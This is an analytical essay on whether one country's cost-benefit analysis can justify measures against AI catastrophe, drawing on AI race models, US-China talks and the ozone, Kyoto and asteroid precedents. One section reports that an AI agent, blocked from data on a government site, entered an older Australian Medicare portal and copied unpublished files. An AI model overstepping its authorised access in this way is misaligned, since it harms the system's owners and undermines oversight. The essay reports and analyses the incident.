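Protection from climate change depends on total effort, because everyone's emissions cuts add up. Testing AI models works much the same way if each untested model carries its own small chance of causing a catastrophe. Every model that a company tests and fixes removes a little of the risk, and each country is tempted to let others do the testing.

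Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link is an island where each landowner builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest section, so nobody gains by building higher than that. Similarly, if several companies have a dangerous model and one of them lets the model's files get stolen, the others' security no longer protects anyone.

When protection depends on the weakest link, a country that skimps loses its own protection too, so it has little temptation to free-ride. But it needs some confidence that the others will do their part. Suppose the $1 billion version of the testing rule, worth $3.4 billion to Americans, protected nobody unless China adopted it too. Americans would gain on average only if the chance of China adopting it were above 29%.

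One country can avert some dangers for everyone. A single successful mission to deflect an asteroid, for example, would protect the whole world. The closest AI equivalent is research that finds and publishes a reliable way to control advanced systems. The benefit to Americans alone would justify a $1 billion program that lowered everyone's risk by one in a million, even if the rest of the world contributed nothing. But two rich countries might each wait for the other to fund the research, and the discovery would protect people only if developers used it. The least careful developer might not use it if it made models slower to build.

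Testing can behave like total effort or like a weakest link, depending on how dangerous the untested models are. Let p_US be the chance that an American system causes a catastrophe and p_CN the chance that a Chinese one does. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

P = 1 − (1 − p_US)(1 − p_CN)

If American and Chinese AI systems each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and testing halves the American chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 1.99% to 1.495%. Americans get 99% of the protection they would have had if Chinese systems were perfectly safe. If each chance is 60%, the same halving lowers the combined chance from 84% to 72%, and Americans get only 40% of that protection. The argument that American rules are pointless without Chinese ones therefore holds only if Chinese systems are very likely to cause a catastrophe,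 and fails if the risk is a few percent.

This calculation assumes that Chinese behavior is fixed, but American caution might change how quickly and carefully Chinese developers proceed. Economists have built models of races to study this.

### A race between AI teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

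A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, even its own, which Armstrong and colleagues thought was close to the real situation at the time. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster whenever the team wins, which happens one time in n. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the loss are equal, at

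s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with μ set to 1. At that value, a team can gain as much by dropping every precaution as by being the most capable team instead of the least capable.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
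| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here. More surprisingly, information about the teams' abilities also raises it. A team that knows it has little ability knows it can win only by taking risks. When everyone's ability is public, the leading team needs to go only just fast enough to discourage the second, which leaves little room for precautions when the race is close.

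Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and reducing enmity through trust and joint projects. They also suggest steering research toward methods where skipping precautions saves little time. If μ is 2 instead of 1, two fully hostile teams that know nothing about either team's ability take every precaution, and the risk falls from 50% to zero.

"Racing to the Precipice" does not consider a law that binds only one team, but the effect can be calculated from its assumptions. Suppose two fully hostile teams have no information about capabilities, μ is 1, and an American law requires full safety from one of them. The other team now wins with probability 1 − s²/2, where s is its own safety level. Its best choice of s rises from 0.5 to 0.82 because it can give up less safety and still stay ahead. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%.

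The law lowers the American team's chance of winning from one in two to one in three. But half its wins would have ended in disaster without the law, and none do with it, so its chance of building a successful AI rises from 25% to 33%. In this case a binding national rule benefits the country that adopts it, even though its rival adopts no rule and the country considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

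That result is weak evidence by itself, because the race happens once, the rival has to believe that the law will hold, and nobody knows who is ahead. But it does show that one country's caution isn't necessarily useless in a competitive race.

### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much gloomier conclusion. Two players, such as the United States and China, are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any mental work a person can. The first to deploy, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and yields a prize V, of which the other player, the follower, gets a share S. With probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. The payoffs are

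Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever the prize is larger than

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

and D doesn't appear in this formula. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike first expects to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait.

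Suppose the leader pays $1 trillion to deploy and wins a $10 trillion prize if there is no catastrophe, while the follower gets nothing. Deployment carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs each player $200 trillion. The leader expects to lose $12 trillion and the follower $20 trillion. Both would lose nothing if nobody deployed, but each player tries to deploy first because the leader loses less than the follower.

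Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from $1.1 trillion to $23.3 trillion. If the catastrophe cost each player $400 trillion instead, the top of the range would rise to $45.6 trillion and the bottom would stay the same. A worse catastrophe therefore makes players more likely to deploy a system they expect to lose from.

The race gets even worse if each side thinks it is more careful than the other. A player who believes its own system is 90% safe and its rival's is 85% safe sees an extra $10 trillion of benefit in going first, which is as much as the prize itself. Tan also doubts that a smaller AI disaster would frighten the players into slowing down, because it would only raise their estimate of D.

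Tan proposes two remedies. One is to make the leader alone liable for a catastrophe. When the liability reaches 2D, a player deploys only if the two players together expect to gain. In the example, 2D is $400 trillion, which Tan concedes nobody could pay. To avoid this problem, the other remedy has developers post money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. Because this loss would be certain, $8 trillion would be enough in the example to make leading no better than following. That is still a huge sum. The American government could demand it from OpenAI, but there is no higher authority to demand it from the United States and China.

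The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, the follower would have to get about 49% of it for the players to deploy only when doing so benefited them jointly. A government that had just won an extremely valuable technology would have to give nearly half the prize to its main rival, and the rival would have to believe beforehand that it would.

Tan's conclusion depends on the assumption that if one player holds back, the other immediately deploys a system that is just as dangerous. Suppose instead that the other player does so with probability q, and otherwise nobody deploys. With S at 0, a player gains by deploying only if

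πV − I > (1 − q)(1 − π)D

When q is 1, the right-hand side is zero and D has no effect, as in Tan's model. When q is lower, a larger D makes waiting more attractive. With the example's numbers, each player should wait unless it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to deploy. If the catastrophe would cost $400 trillion, that threshold is 80%. Fear of a worse catastrophe then makes restraint easier, which reverses Tan's result.

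Three RAND researchers, Abraham, Kavner and Moon, came to a similar view in 2025. As Tan describes their model, two countries can settle into mutual restraint once the expected loss from an unsafe system exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that they modeled the choice before the race starts, and that in a race already underway a country has to expect its rival to speed up. That may be true, but it depends on how the United States and China behave, which the algebra doesn't establish.

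The size of the catastrophe also matters in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because a team that fears disaster far more than defeat has low enmity (e). Tan's figures imply an e of about 0.05. With μ at 1, two teams then take full precautions if neither knows its own or the other's ability. The risk is about 5% if both teams know both abilities, but 36% if each knows only its own, so low enmity doesn't always solve the problem.

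In both models, each player counts only the effects on itself. Tan's social optimum adds up the losses of only the two players, so it leaves out the billions of people who live in neither country. Counting everyone would make deployment harder to justify, but a player certain that its rival will deploy anyway would still have reason to go first.

### When development moves abroad

A strict national rule can also lead companies to move their work abroad. If they do, the country loses part of the industry but still faces some of the risk, because an unsafe system built abroad can still kill its residents.

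Suppose the testing rule halves the danger from American models, but some development moves to a country with no such rule and stays as dangerous as before. The benefit shrinks in proportion to the share that moves. The $1 billion version, worth $3.4 billion to Americans, covers its cost unless more than 71% of development leaves. The $20 billion version passes a global analysis until 76% leaves. If systems built in the new country are 50% more dangerous than untested American ones, the benefit disappears once half of development has moved, and the rule makes everyone less safe if more moves.

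It is hard to say how much would leave. A company can rent computers abroad fairly easily, but moving its researchers, investors and customers is harder. The best recent evidence comes from restrictions on chips. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centers. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a license to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States.

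American officials evidently think that companies move computing abroad to get around national restrictions. The rule also shows that a country that controls the supply of chips can extend its restrictions to computing done in other countries. But the United States was trying to hold back a competitor, and Chinese companies looking for chips they couldn't buy at home may behave quite differently from American companies avoiding a safety test.

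Using this power can provoke retaliation. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and China's suspension of its own ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Netherlands, home of the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, have some of the same power. If they used it to demand safety tests, a company couldn't avoid the tests by moving a laboratory out of the United States.

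A government can also regulate models based on where they are sold instead of where they are built. An American rule that covered every model sold in the United States would give companies little reason to move, since few could afford to lose American customers. But it would not cover a developer that never sells to Americans, such as a foreign army.

Countries with neither AI developers nor chips can still regulate the AI companies that sell in their markets, and most of the cost of doing so falls on foreigners. Australia has about 28 million people, so a rule that cut everyone's risk of death by one in a million would save about 28 Australians, worth $280 million at $10 million a life. If the rule cost $1 billion and Australians paid for all of it, it would fail a domestic cost-benefit test. If foreign shareholders bore 80% of the cost, Australians would pay $200 million and the rule would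 pass. Domestic-only analysis usually gives a country reason to do too little about a global risk, but here it could make a country stricter, because it leaves out the costs to foreigners.

Australia has limited leverage over AI companies because they can leave, and a company could do without Australia more easily than Australian hospitals and banks could do without AI. Larger markets have more leverage, and the European Union has already used its own to impose duties on AI providers, though Druzin and colleagues find that its AI Act doesn't directly address the risk of human extinction.

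### The United States, China and the companies

American policy has moved away from restraint since January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on standards for AI development. Druzin and colleagues add that competition intensified when the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-Max challenged the American lead.

In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to the two governments' statements quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

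Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

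Most of this requires little sacrifice from either side. Each country benefits from being warned about the other's accidents, so neither has much temptation to free-ride on an incident channel. Sharing test methods could make both countries' AI models safer, and it can be done without revealing who is ahead, which is the kind of information that raises the risk in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Nothing announced so far requires either country to slow down. The talks are useful evidence that rivals can cooperate when they have little to lose, but they don't test whether either country would give up an advantage.

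Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi asked for joint work to keep AI under human control.

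Trump's stated reason for avoiding new guardrails was to preserve American leadership. His position therefore looks more like pursuit of the private prize in the race models than like free-riding, in which a country holds back because others will provide the protection. A president who thought the danger was small would also refuse new guardrails. Xi's appeal is weak evidence of the opposite attitude, because a country that can't buy the best American chips has its own reasons to want a slower race.

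The companies seem more willing to slow down together than alone. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. A company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals, so it makes sense that Amodei asked for coordination on pace. His essay is some evidence that the companies face the problem the race models describe, but a company near the front might also want an agreement that stops others from catching up.

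Later that month, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It may work for precautions that a company would want anyway, such as security against embarrassing break-ins. It does much less for precautions that are worthwhile only if competitors take them too, and the Shenzhen meeting in November didn't produce any binding limit that would require such precautions.

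### An American agent in an Australian portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, was researching Australian spending on medicines. When a government site blocked it from some of the data, the agent got into an older portal belonging to the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It copied unpublished statistics and internal files, though the government believes it didn't reach any personal records, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

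OpenAI found the intrusion on August 11 and told Australia on September 10 by emailing a general address for reporting security flaws. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that the deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a week before the government got formal notice.

The harm was small. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese calling the intrusion's direct implications minor. But an American company's AI did damage in another country, and the injured country had little authority. The intrusion broke no current Australian law, according to HeadTopics, and the police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

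An American domestic-only analysis of a rule against such intrusions would have put no value on the Australian damage. But standing may not be why the United States had no such rule. American officials weren't adopting strict rules to protect Americans from AI agents either, so the case doesn't show whether the reason was indifference to foreigners or a general dislike of regulation.

Australia's response is more informative. On November 10, its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident and proposed an AI safety regulator. Companies would have to allow independent tests of their models and report incidents quickly, or face significant penalties. The rules would cover "all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia", according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, so a company couldn't avoid them by moving its laboratory.

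Australia is proposing to act early, although under the carbon model a country with 0.3% of the world's people should contribute almost nothing to a global public good. It is doing so because foreign companies would pay much of the cost and Australia would get much of the benefit, since its officials would hear about intrusions into Australian computers. Other countries might still benefit, because a company that fixes a model to satisfy Australian testers will probably sell the same model elsewhere.

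Tan predicted that small disasters would change the race only if governments responded by changing the payoffs, for example through liability. The Medicare case has started to change those payoffs in one country. The review suggested a new offense for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its AI model from doing harm. OpenAI's behavior has already changed a little. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests and had reported another intrusion, into a New South Wales database, within 48 hours. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure.

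None of this is law yet, and the published review creates no new duty by itself (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government hoped to introduce bills before the end of 2026 and pass them early in 2027. Australia's leverage will be tested if a company finds the final rules expensive and has to choose between obeying them and giving up its Australian customers.

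## Has a domestic count ever justified action against a global hazard?

In the late 1980s, EPA estimated that halving US use of ozone-destroying chemicals would bring Americans benefits worth about 65 times their costs, even if no other country acted. Foreigners had no standing in that estimate. A 2003 NASA study of asteroid searches counted foreigners too, but it would probably have reached the same conclusion without them.

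### Ozone and the Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer screens out ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. A CFC molecule released in Ohio can destroy ozone over Australia, so the harm crosses borders, much as it does with carbon dioxide.

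In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to limit ozone-depleting chemicals. EPA's rule to implement it would cut American CFC production to half its 1986 level by 1998, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) gives EPA's estimates, in 1985 dollars, of what this was worth to the United States, citing Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2005).

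| Policy | Benefit to Americans | Cost to Americans | Ozone lost by 2050 | Ozone lost by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | None | None | 15.7% | 50% |
| United States acts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | 10.4% | 49% |
| Other countries join | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | 1.9% | 1.2% |

Most of the benefit came from preventing cancer. EPA expected ozone loss to cause more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 if nobody acted. It expected halving CFC use to reduce those deaths to about 200,000, and cataract cases from over 25 million to two million.

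Even if deaths accounted for the whole $3,575 billion, each death avoided would be valued at only about $700,000. That is low for a value of a statistical life, probably because many of the deaths were a century or more away and EPA discounted them. Sunstein notes that the analysts chose a relatively low discount rate. A higher rate would have reduced the benefits, perhaps by a lot, but acting alone would have failed the cost-benefit test only if the benefits had fallen by more than 98%.

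A separate estimate of the protocol's worldwide benefits is much lower. Using a 1997 Canadian study, Sunstein puts them at about $1.1 trillion, including 333,500 avoided skin cancer deaths valued at about $1 million each, against costs of $235 billion. The whole world can't gain less than a third of what the United States gains, so the two estimates must rest on different assumptions. For one, the Canadian study stops in 2060, a century before EPA's does. But even on the Canadian figures, Americans would need to receive only about 2% of the world's benefits to cover their $21 billion in costs.

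### Why acting alone was worth it

The United States used nearly half the world's CFCs in the mid-1970s, so it could protect its own residents by cutting its own use. But acting alone would mostly have delayed the ozone loss, because other countries' use was growing. American cuts alone would have prevented over a third of the loss that the Montreal Protocol was expected to prevent by 2050, but almost none of it by 2100.

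The harm also fell heavily on Americans. Skin cancer from ozone loss mainly threatens people with light skin, and Sunstein suggests that countries with mostly dark-skinned populations had relatively little to gain. Those countries might have reached a different answer with the same domestic test. Developing countries joined after the protocol gave them more time to comply and rich countries set up a fund, initially $400 million, to help them.

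The measures were also cheap. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 at little cost, and American companies were making progress on substitutes for other uses. Britain faced the same hazard but resisted strict controls, partly to protect Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest CFC producers. By 1990 the company saw that it could profit from substitutes, and the European Community was pressing for a complete phase-out.

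Acting alone was worthwhile for the United States, but it had good reason to want a treaty because other countries' participation added $2.2 trillion to the American benefit without raising the estimated American cost.

### Did the analysis affect the decision?

There is decent evidence that it did. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) describes declassified documents, including an internal White House cost-benefit analysis that helped settle the dispute among Reagan's officials. In *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (2003), DeCanio also concludes that economic arguments played a significant role.

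EPA's preliminary analysis of costs and benefits came early enough that it could have influenced the American negotiating position on the Montreal Protocol. A draft of the *Statement of Eileen Claussen* (1987), prepared for a Senate hearing in May, four months before the signing, presents that analysis. EPA's final *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) came out almost a year after the signing, too late to affect the American position.

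Others think the cost-benefit numbers mattered less. Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, disputes Sunstein's claim that the lesson of the Montreal Protocol is to use cost-benefit analysis. Militello (2019), in *The Battle of Montreal*, argues that the United States used the protocol to impose on other countries a level of protection it already enforced at home. That fairly describes 1983, when American negotiators asked other countries to copy the US spray can ban. A self-interested country that had already paid for its own ban would also have done this.

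The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Doomsday Déjà vu* claims that ozone loss was much less serious than people feared and that the controls have been expensive. EPA may well have overestimated the danger, but at the cost it expected, the domestic case would fail only if it had done so by a factor of 65. The countries also went much further than EPA assumed in its $21 billion estimate. EPA's administrator called for a complete phase-out in September 1988 (the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation*), and the parties agreed to one for several CFCs in 1990. A high cost for the phase-out would not show that the original 50% cut was a mistake.

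### Why Kyoto failed the same test

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 would have required the United States to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 7% below their 1990 level. Using work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, Sunstein puts the cost to the United States at $325 billion in 1990 dollars. He puts the benefit to the United States at $12 billion if every party complied, and makes the rough assumption that it would have been zero if the United States acted alone.

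Cutting fossil fuel use was far more expensive than replacing CFCs, and the Kyoto Protocol would have achieved much less than the Montreal Protocol. Kyoto required no cuts from China, India or other developing countries, whose emissions were growing fast. Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. They also expected climate change to do less damage in the United States than in most other places.

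On these numbers, Kyoto would have failed a cost-benefit test even if the United States had counted benefits to foreigners. The worldwide benefits were $96 billion, eight times the domestic benefits, but the costs were at least $217 billion. The comparison with Montreal is therefore weak evidence about standing, and better evidence that a measure's cost and effectiveness can matter more.

Sunstein uses the figures, which he doesn't endorse, to show what influential analysts believed at the time. The government's later global carbon values would make the same cuts look much more worthwhile. Nordhaus and Boyer's cost estimates ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits. Even the lowest was over seven times the $12 billion benefit. Peter Orszag, then director of the Congressional Budget Office, and his colleague Terry Dinan agreed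 that a global carbon tax or permit market would lower the cost of cutting emissions, but thought it much less likely to change which countries benefit (Orszag and Dinan 2008).

Daniel Magraw, replying to a shorter version of the article (Sunstein 2008), objected that it plays down the differences between ozone loss and climate change. The two problems do differ a great deal, which is also a reason to be cautious about using either as a model for AI.

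### The search for asteroids

Asteroids are a useful second case because one country can pay for the entire search. NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) examined whether it was worth looking for asteroids less than a kilometer across, since an existing program was already finding most of the larger ones. The study estimated that the asteroids still undiscovered in 2008 would cause about 300 casualties a year worldwide, averaged over centuries in which almost every year has none. It recommended finding 90% of the dangerous objects wider than 140 meters, which would reduce the average to under 30. Suitable telescopes would cost $236 million to $397 million, including ten years of operation.

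The study counted casualties in every country without arguing for that choice. Its main analysis valued each at $1.6 million, which is an American value of $6.96 million scaled to world income. As a check, the team repeated the analysis with American values for life and property. This raised the benefits roughly four to six times, so the team seems to have kept the same worldwide casualties and changed only the dollar values. About half of the 300 casualties represented property damage from tsunamis, not expected deaths.

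NASA's tables don't appear to include a count of Americans alone, but a rough one is easy to make. If Americans suffer 4.2% of the harm, in line with their present share of world population, the domestic benefit is 4.2% of the benefit at American values. The table applies this calculation to a $328 million telescope in a Venus-like orbit, one of the few options that would meet the goal within ten years, and each entry is the benefit per dollar spent.

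| Whose losses count, and at what value | Ten years, NASA's central estimate of the hazard | Ten years, its lowest estimate | Twenty years, its lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, worldwide values | $13.30 | $2.90 | $6.70 |
| Everyone, American values | $63.70 | $16.40 | $33.60 |
| Americans only, American values | $2.70 | $0.70 | $1.40 |

On the central estimate of the hazard, the telescope's benefits exceed its cost whether the analysis counts only domestic losses or losses worldwide. On the lowest estimate, with benefits counted for only ten years, they exceed the cost only if foreign losses are included. But ten years is too short, because a catalog of orbits remains useful long after the telescope stops working. Over twenty years, the domestic benefits alone exceed the cost even on the lowest estimate.

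These benefits depend on someone deflecting any asteroid found on a collision course, and the $328 million doesn't cover the cost of deflection. The chance of needing a deflection mission this century is low, so its expected cost probably wouldn't change the result.

Congress later told NASA to find 90% of the objects wider than 140 meters by 2020 (*NEO Survey*). *Update to determine the feasibility of enhancing the search and characterization* (Stokes, 2017) again recommended removing 90% of the risk from objects less than a kilometer across.

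### How much carries over to AI

Some AI measures, such as testing models before release or protecting them from theft, are cheap, as the ozone controls were. A long halt to AI development would be more like Kyoto, because it would be expensive and, if it bound only American companies, would leave out China. The margin for error may also be much smaller for AI than it was for ozone. Even the $1 billion version of the testing rule returns only $3.40 to Americans for each dollar of cost, and only if it cuts everyone's risk of death by one in a million, an effect nobody has measured.

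AI measures do not meet the condition that substitutes be nearly ready. Refrigerators could still be kept cold without CFCs. *Impact on ozone attainment of CFC (chlorofluorocarbon) controls* estimated that substitute chemicals might eliminate 90% or more of the emissions. The substitutes were not quite ready when governments signed the protocol. By November 1988, according to GAO's *Stratospheric Ozone*, EPA had worked out how it would assess their safety, but producers were still testing the leading ones. Nobody has an AI system that does the work of the most capable models and is known to be safe. The nearest equivalent would be a reliable way to control advanced systems without making them much slower or more expensive to build. A company that owned such a method might want a rule requiring it, as DuPont came to support limits on CFCs once it had made progress on substitutes.

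The causal science of AI catastrophe is much less settled than that of ozone loss, though the ozone science was itself less settled in 1987 than people sometimes claim. Scientists had a specific chemical explanation and had measured a 40% fall in ozone over Antarctica, but they were still reviewing the evidence when governments signed the protocol. A panel set up by NASA named CFCs as the main cause of the Antarctic hole in 1988, as Sunstein recounts, and a July 1989 assessment published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP 1989) found that the evidence "strongly indicates" that mostly man-made chemicals were responsible. Signing before either review came out made sense because acting cost so little. With AI, experts still disagree about how a catastrophe would happen, and they have no measurement comparable to the fall in ozone over Antarctica.

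Asteroid risk has the firmest numbers. Astronomers can count the objects and calculate their orbits, and craters independently record past impacts. NASA estimated that an asteroid over a kilometer wide hits the Earth about once in half a million years. Even so, the telescope's ten-year benefits varied 19-fold between the lowest and highest estimates of the hazard. AI has no comparable record. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal shows that an AI agent can get into systems it shouldn't, but it barely helps in estimating the chance that AI kills billions of people.

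The condition that one country can do a lot by itself partly holds for AI. Many of the leading AI companies are American, so the United States has some of the influence over AI that it had over CFCs in the 1970s. That influence will shrink if developers elsewhere catch up. An American rule could still be worth its cost if it prevented a catastrophe before then, or gave other governments time to adopt their own rules.

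## Does a domestic-only analysis already justify costly measures against AI catastrophe?

A domestic-only analysis probably justifies cheap measures. If the United States spent $10 billion on AI safety and counted only American lives, the spending would break even if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe over the next decade by about 0.0015 percentage points. Economists have also argued for spending several percent of GDP, but their calculations are much less convincing.

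### A $400 billion package against three dangers

The clearest domestic calculation is in Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). Longtermists are particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future, and often argue that extinction would be terrible because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley wanted to give governments an argument that doesn't depend on counting those future lives, and theirs doesn't depend on counting foreign lives either.

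The judge Richard Posner, in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), and Jason Matheny, in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), had already used the value of life to argue that people would pay a great deal to avoid extinction. Shulman and Thornley warn against counting future generations when measuring a project's cost-effectiveness and then comparing the result with a threshold from standard cost-benefit analysis, and they cite Matheny's article as an example. They think a government that funded every project that passed this test would spend far more than most of its citizens would accept.

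Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if it stays constant. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

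Their package includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that would look for new germs in wastewater, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in five steps:

- A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's chance of dying in it is at least 5/9.
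- Lowering the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
- Multiplied by 330 million Americans, that saves at least 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation used for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the government pays the whole cost now and the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces the $1.27 trillion to $646 billion.

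The $646 billion benefit exceeds the cost by about 60%, and the calculation gives foreigners no standing. An agency could present this calculation under the 2003 Circular A-4. The benefit would still exceed the cost if Americans not yet born were also left out. Shulman and Thornley estimate that about 80% of the American life-years saved would go to people alive today, and 80% of $646 billion is $517 billion.

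Shulman and Thornley also checked the result against a standard from health care, where American researchers often ask whether a treatment costs less than $50,000 per year of healthy life. Updating that figure for inflation and growth gives more than $100,000. At $100,000 a year, the package is worth $412 billion, barely enough to cover its cost. At $50,000 it would be worth less than it costs, though they believe many of its parts would still be worth funding.

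### What the AI part has to achieve

Very little of the package is about AI. Shulman and Thornley project a cost of $319.6 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. About $300 billion of the projected cost is for pandemics, including $122 billion for the wastewater network. They allow at most $10 billion each for nuclear risk and AI.

The pandemic measures also have a justification that AI safety lacks. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If the measures cut the annual chance of another pandemic that bad by 0.2 percentage points, they would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than they cost. About one such pandemic has happened each century, so this argument doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. That makes it the best-supported part of the case for the package, though it has the least to do with AI.

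The AI part needs its own test. An analyst who can't say how much a measure would lower the risk can still work out its break-even risk reduction, the smallest fall in the probability of catastrophe at which the benefits equal the cost. It is

Δp = C / (N × f × V × d)

where C is the cost, N is the number of residents, f is the share of them a catastrophe would kill, V is the VSL, and d is the value today of a dollar of benefit when the benefit arrives. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, each percentage point of risk removed is worth $6.46 trillion to Americans. A $10 billion program therefore breaks even at about 0.0015 points, or a little more than one chance in 65,000.

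The table gives break-even figures for four costs. The cautious column uses the $7 million VSL and a 7% discount rate. The central column uses a 3% discount rate and a VSL of $11.8 million, the Department of Transportation's main value for 2021. The last row uses an American GDP of $31 trillion.

| Measure | Cost | Break-even, cautious | Break-even, central |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI part of the package | $10 billion | 0.0015 points | 0.0006 points |
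| Hypothetical AI testing rule | $20 billion | 0.0031 points | 0.0012 points |
| Whole package | $400 billion | 0.062 points | 0.025 points |
| 1% of GDP every year for ten years | $3.1 trillion | 0.48 points | 0.19 points |

Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century comes to about 1.05% per decade. To break even, the $10 billion AI research program, which would cost $30 per American, would have to remove about 0.15% of that risk. If the risk is a tenth as large, the program would have to remove 1.5% of it. Both reductions seem modest for a program that size, although nobody has shown that it would achieve them. Spending 1% of GDP for a decade would have to achieve far more, removing nearly half of the AI risk implied by Ord's estimate to break even on the cautious figures.

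This reasoning is much weaker for smaller or poorer countries. A country with a fifth of the American population and a VSL a fifth as high, as Britain roughly has, would get only a twenty-fifth of the benefit. The 0.1-point cut would be worth $26 billion to its residents, far less than the package costs, and a $10 billion AI program would need a 0.039-point cut to break even.

### Would every part of the package pass?

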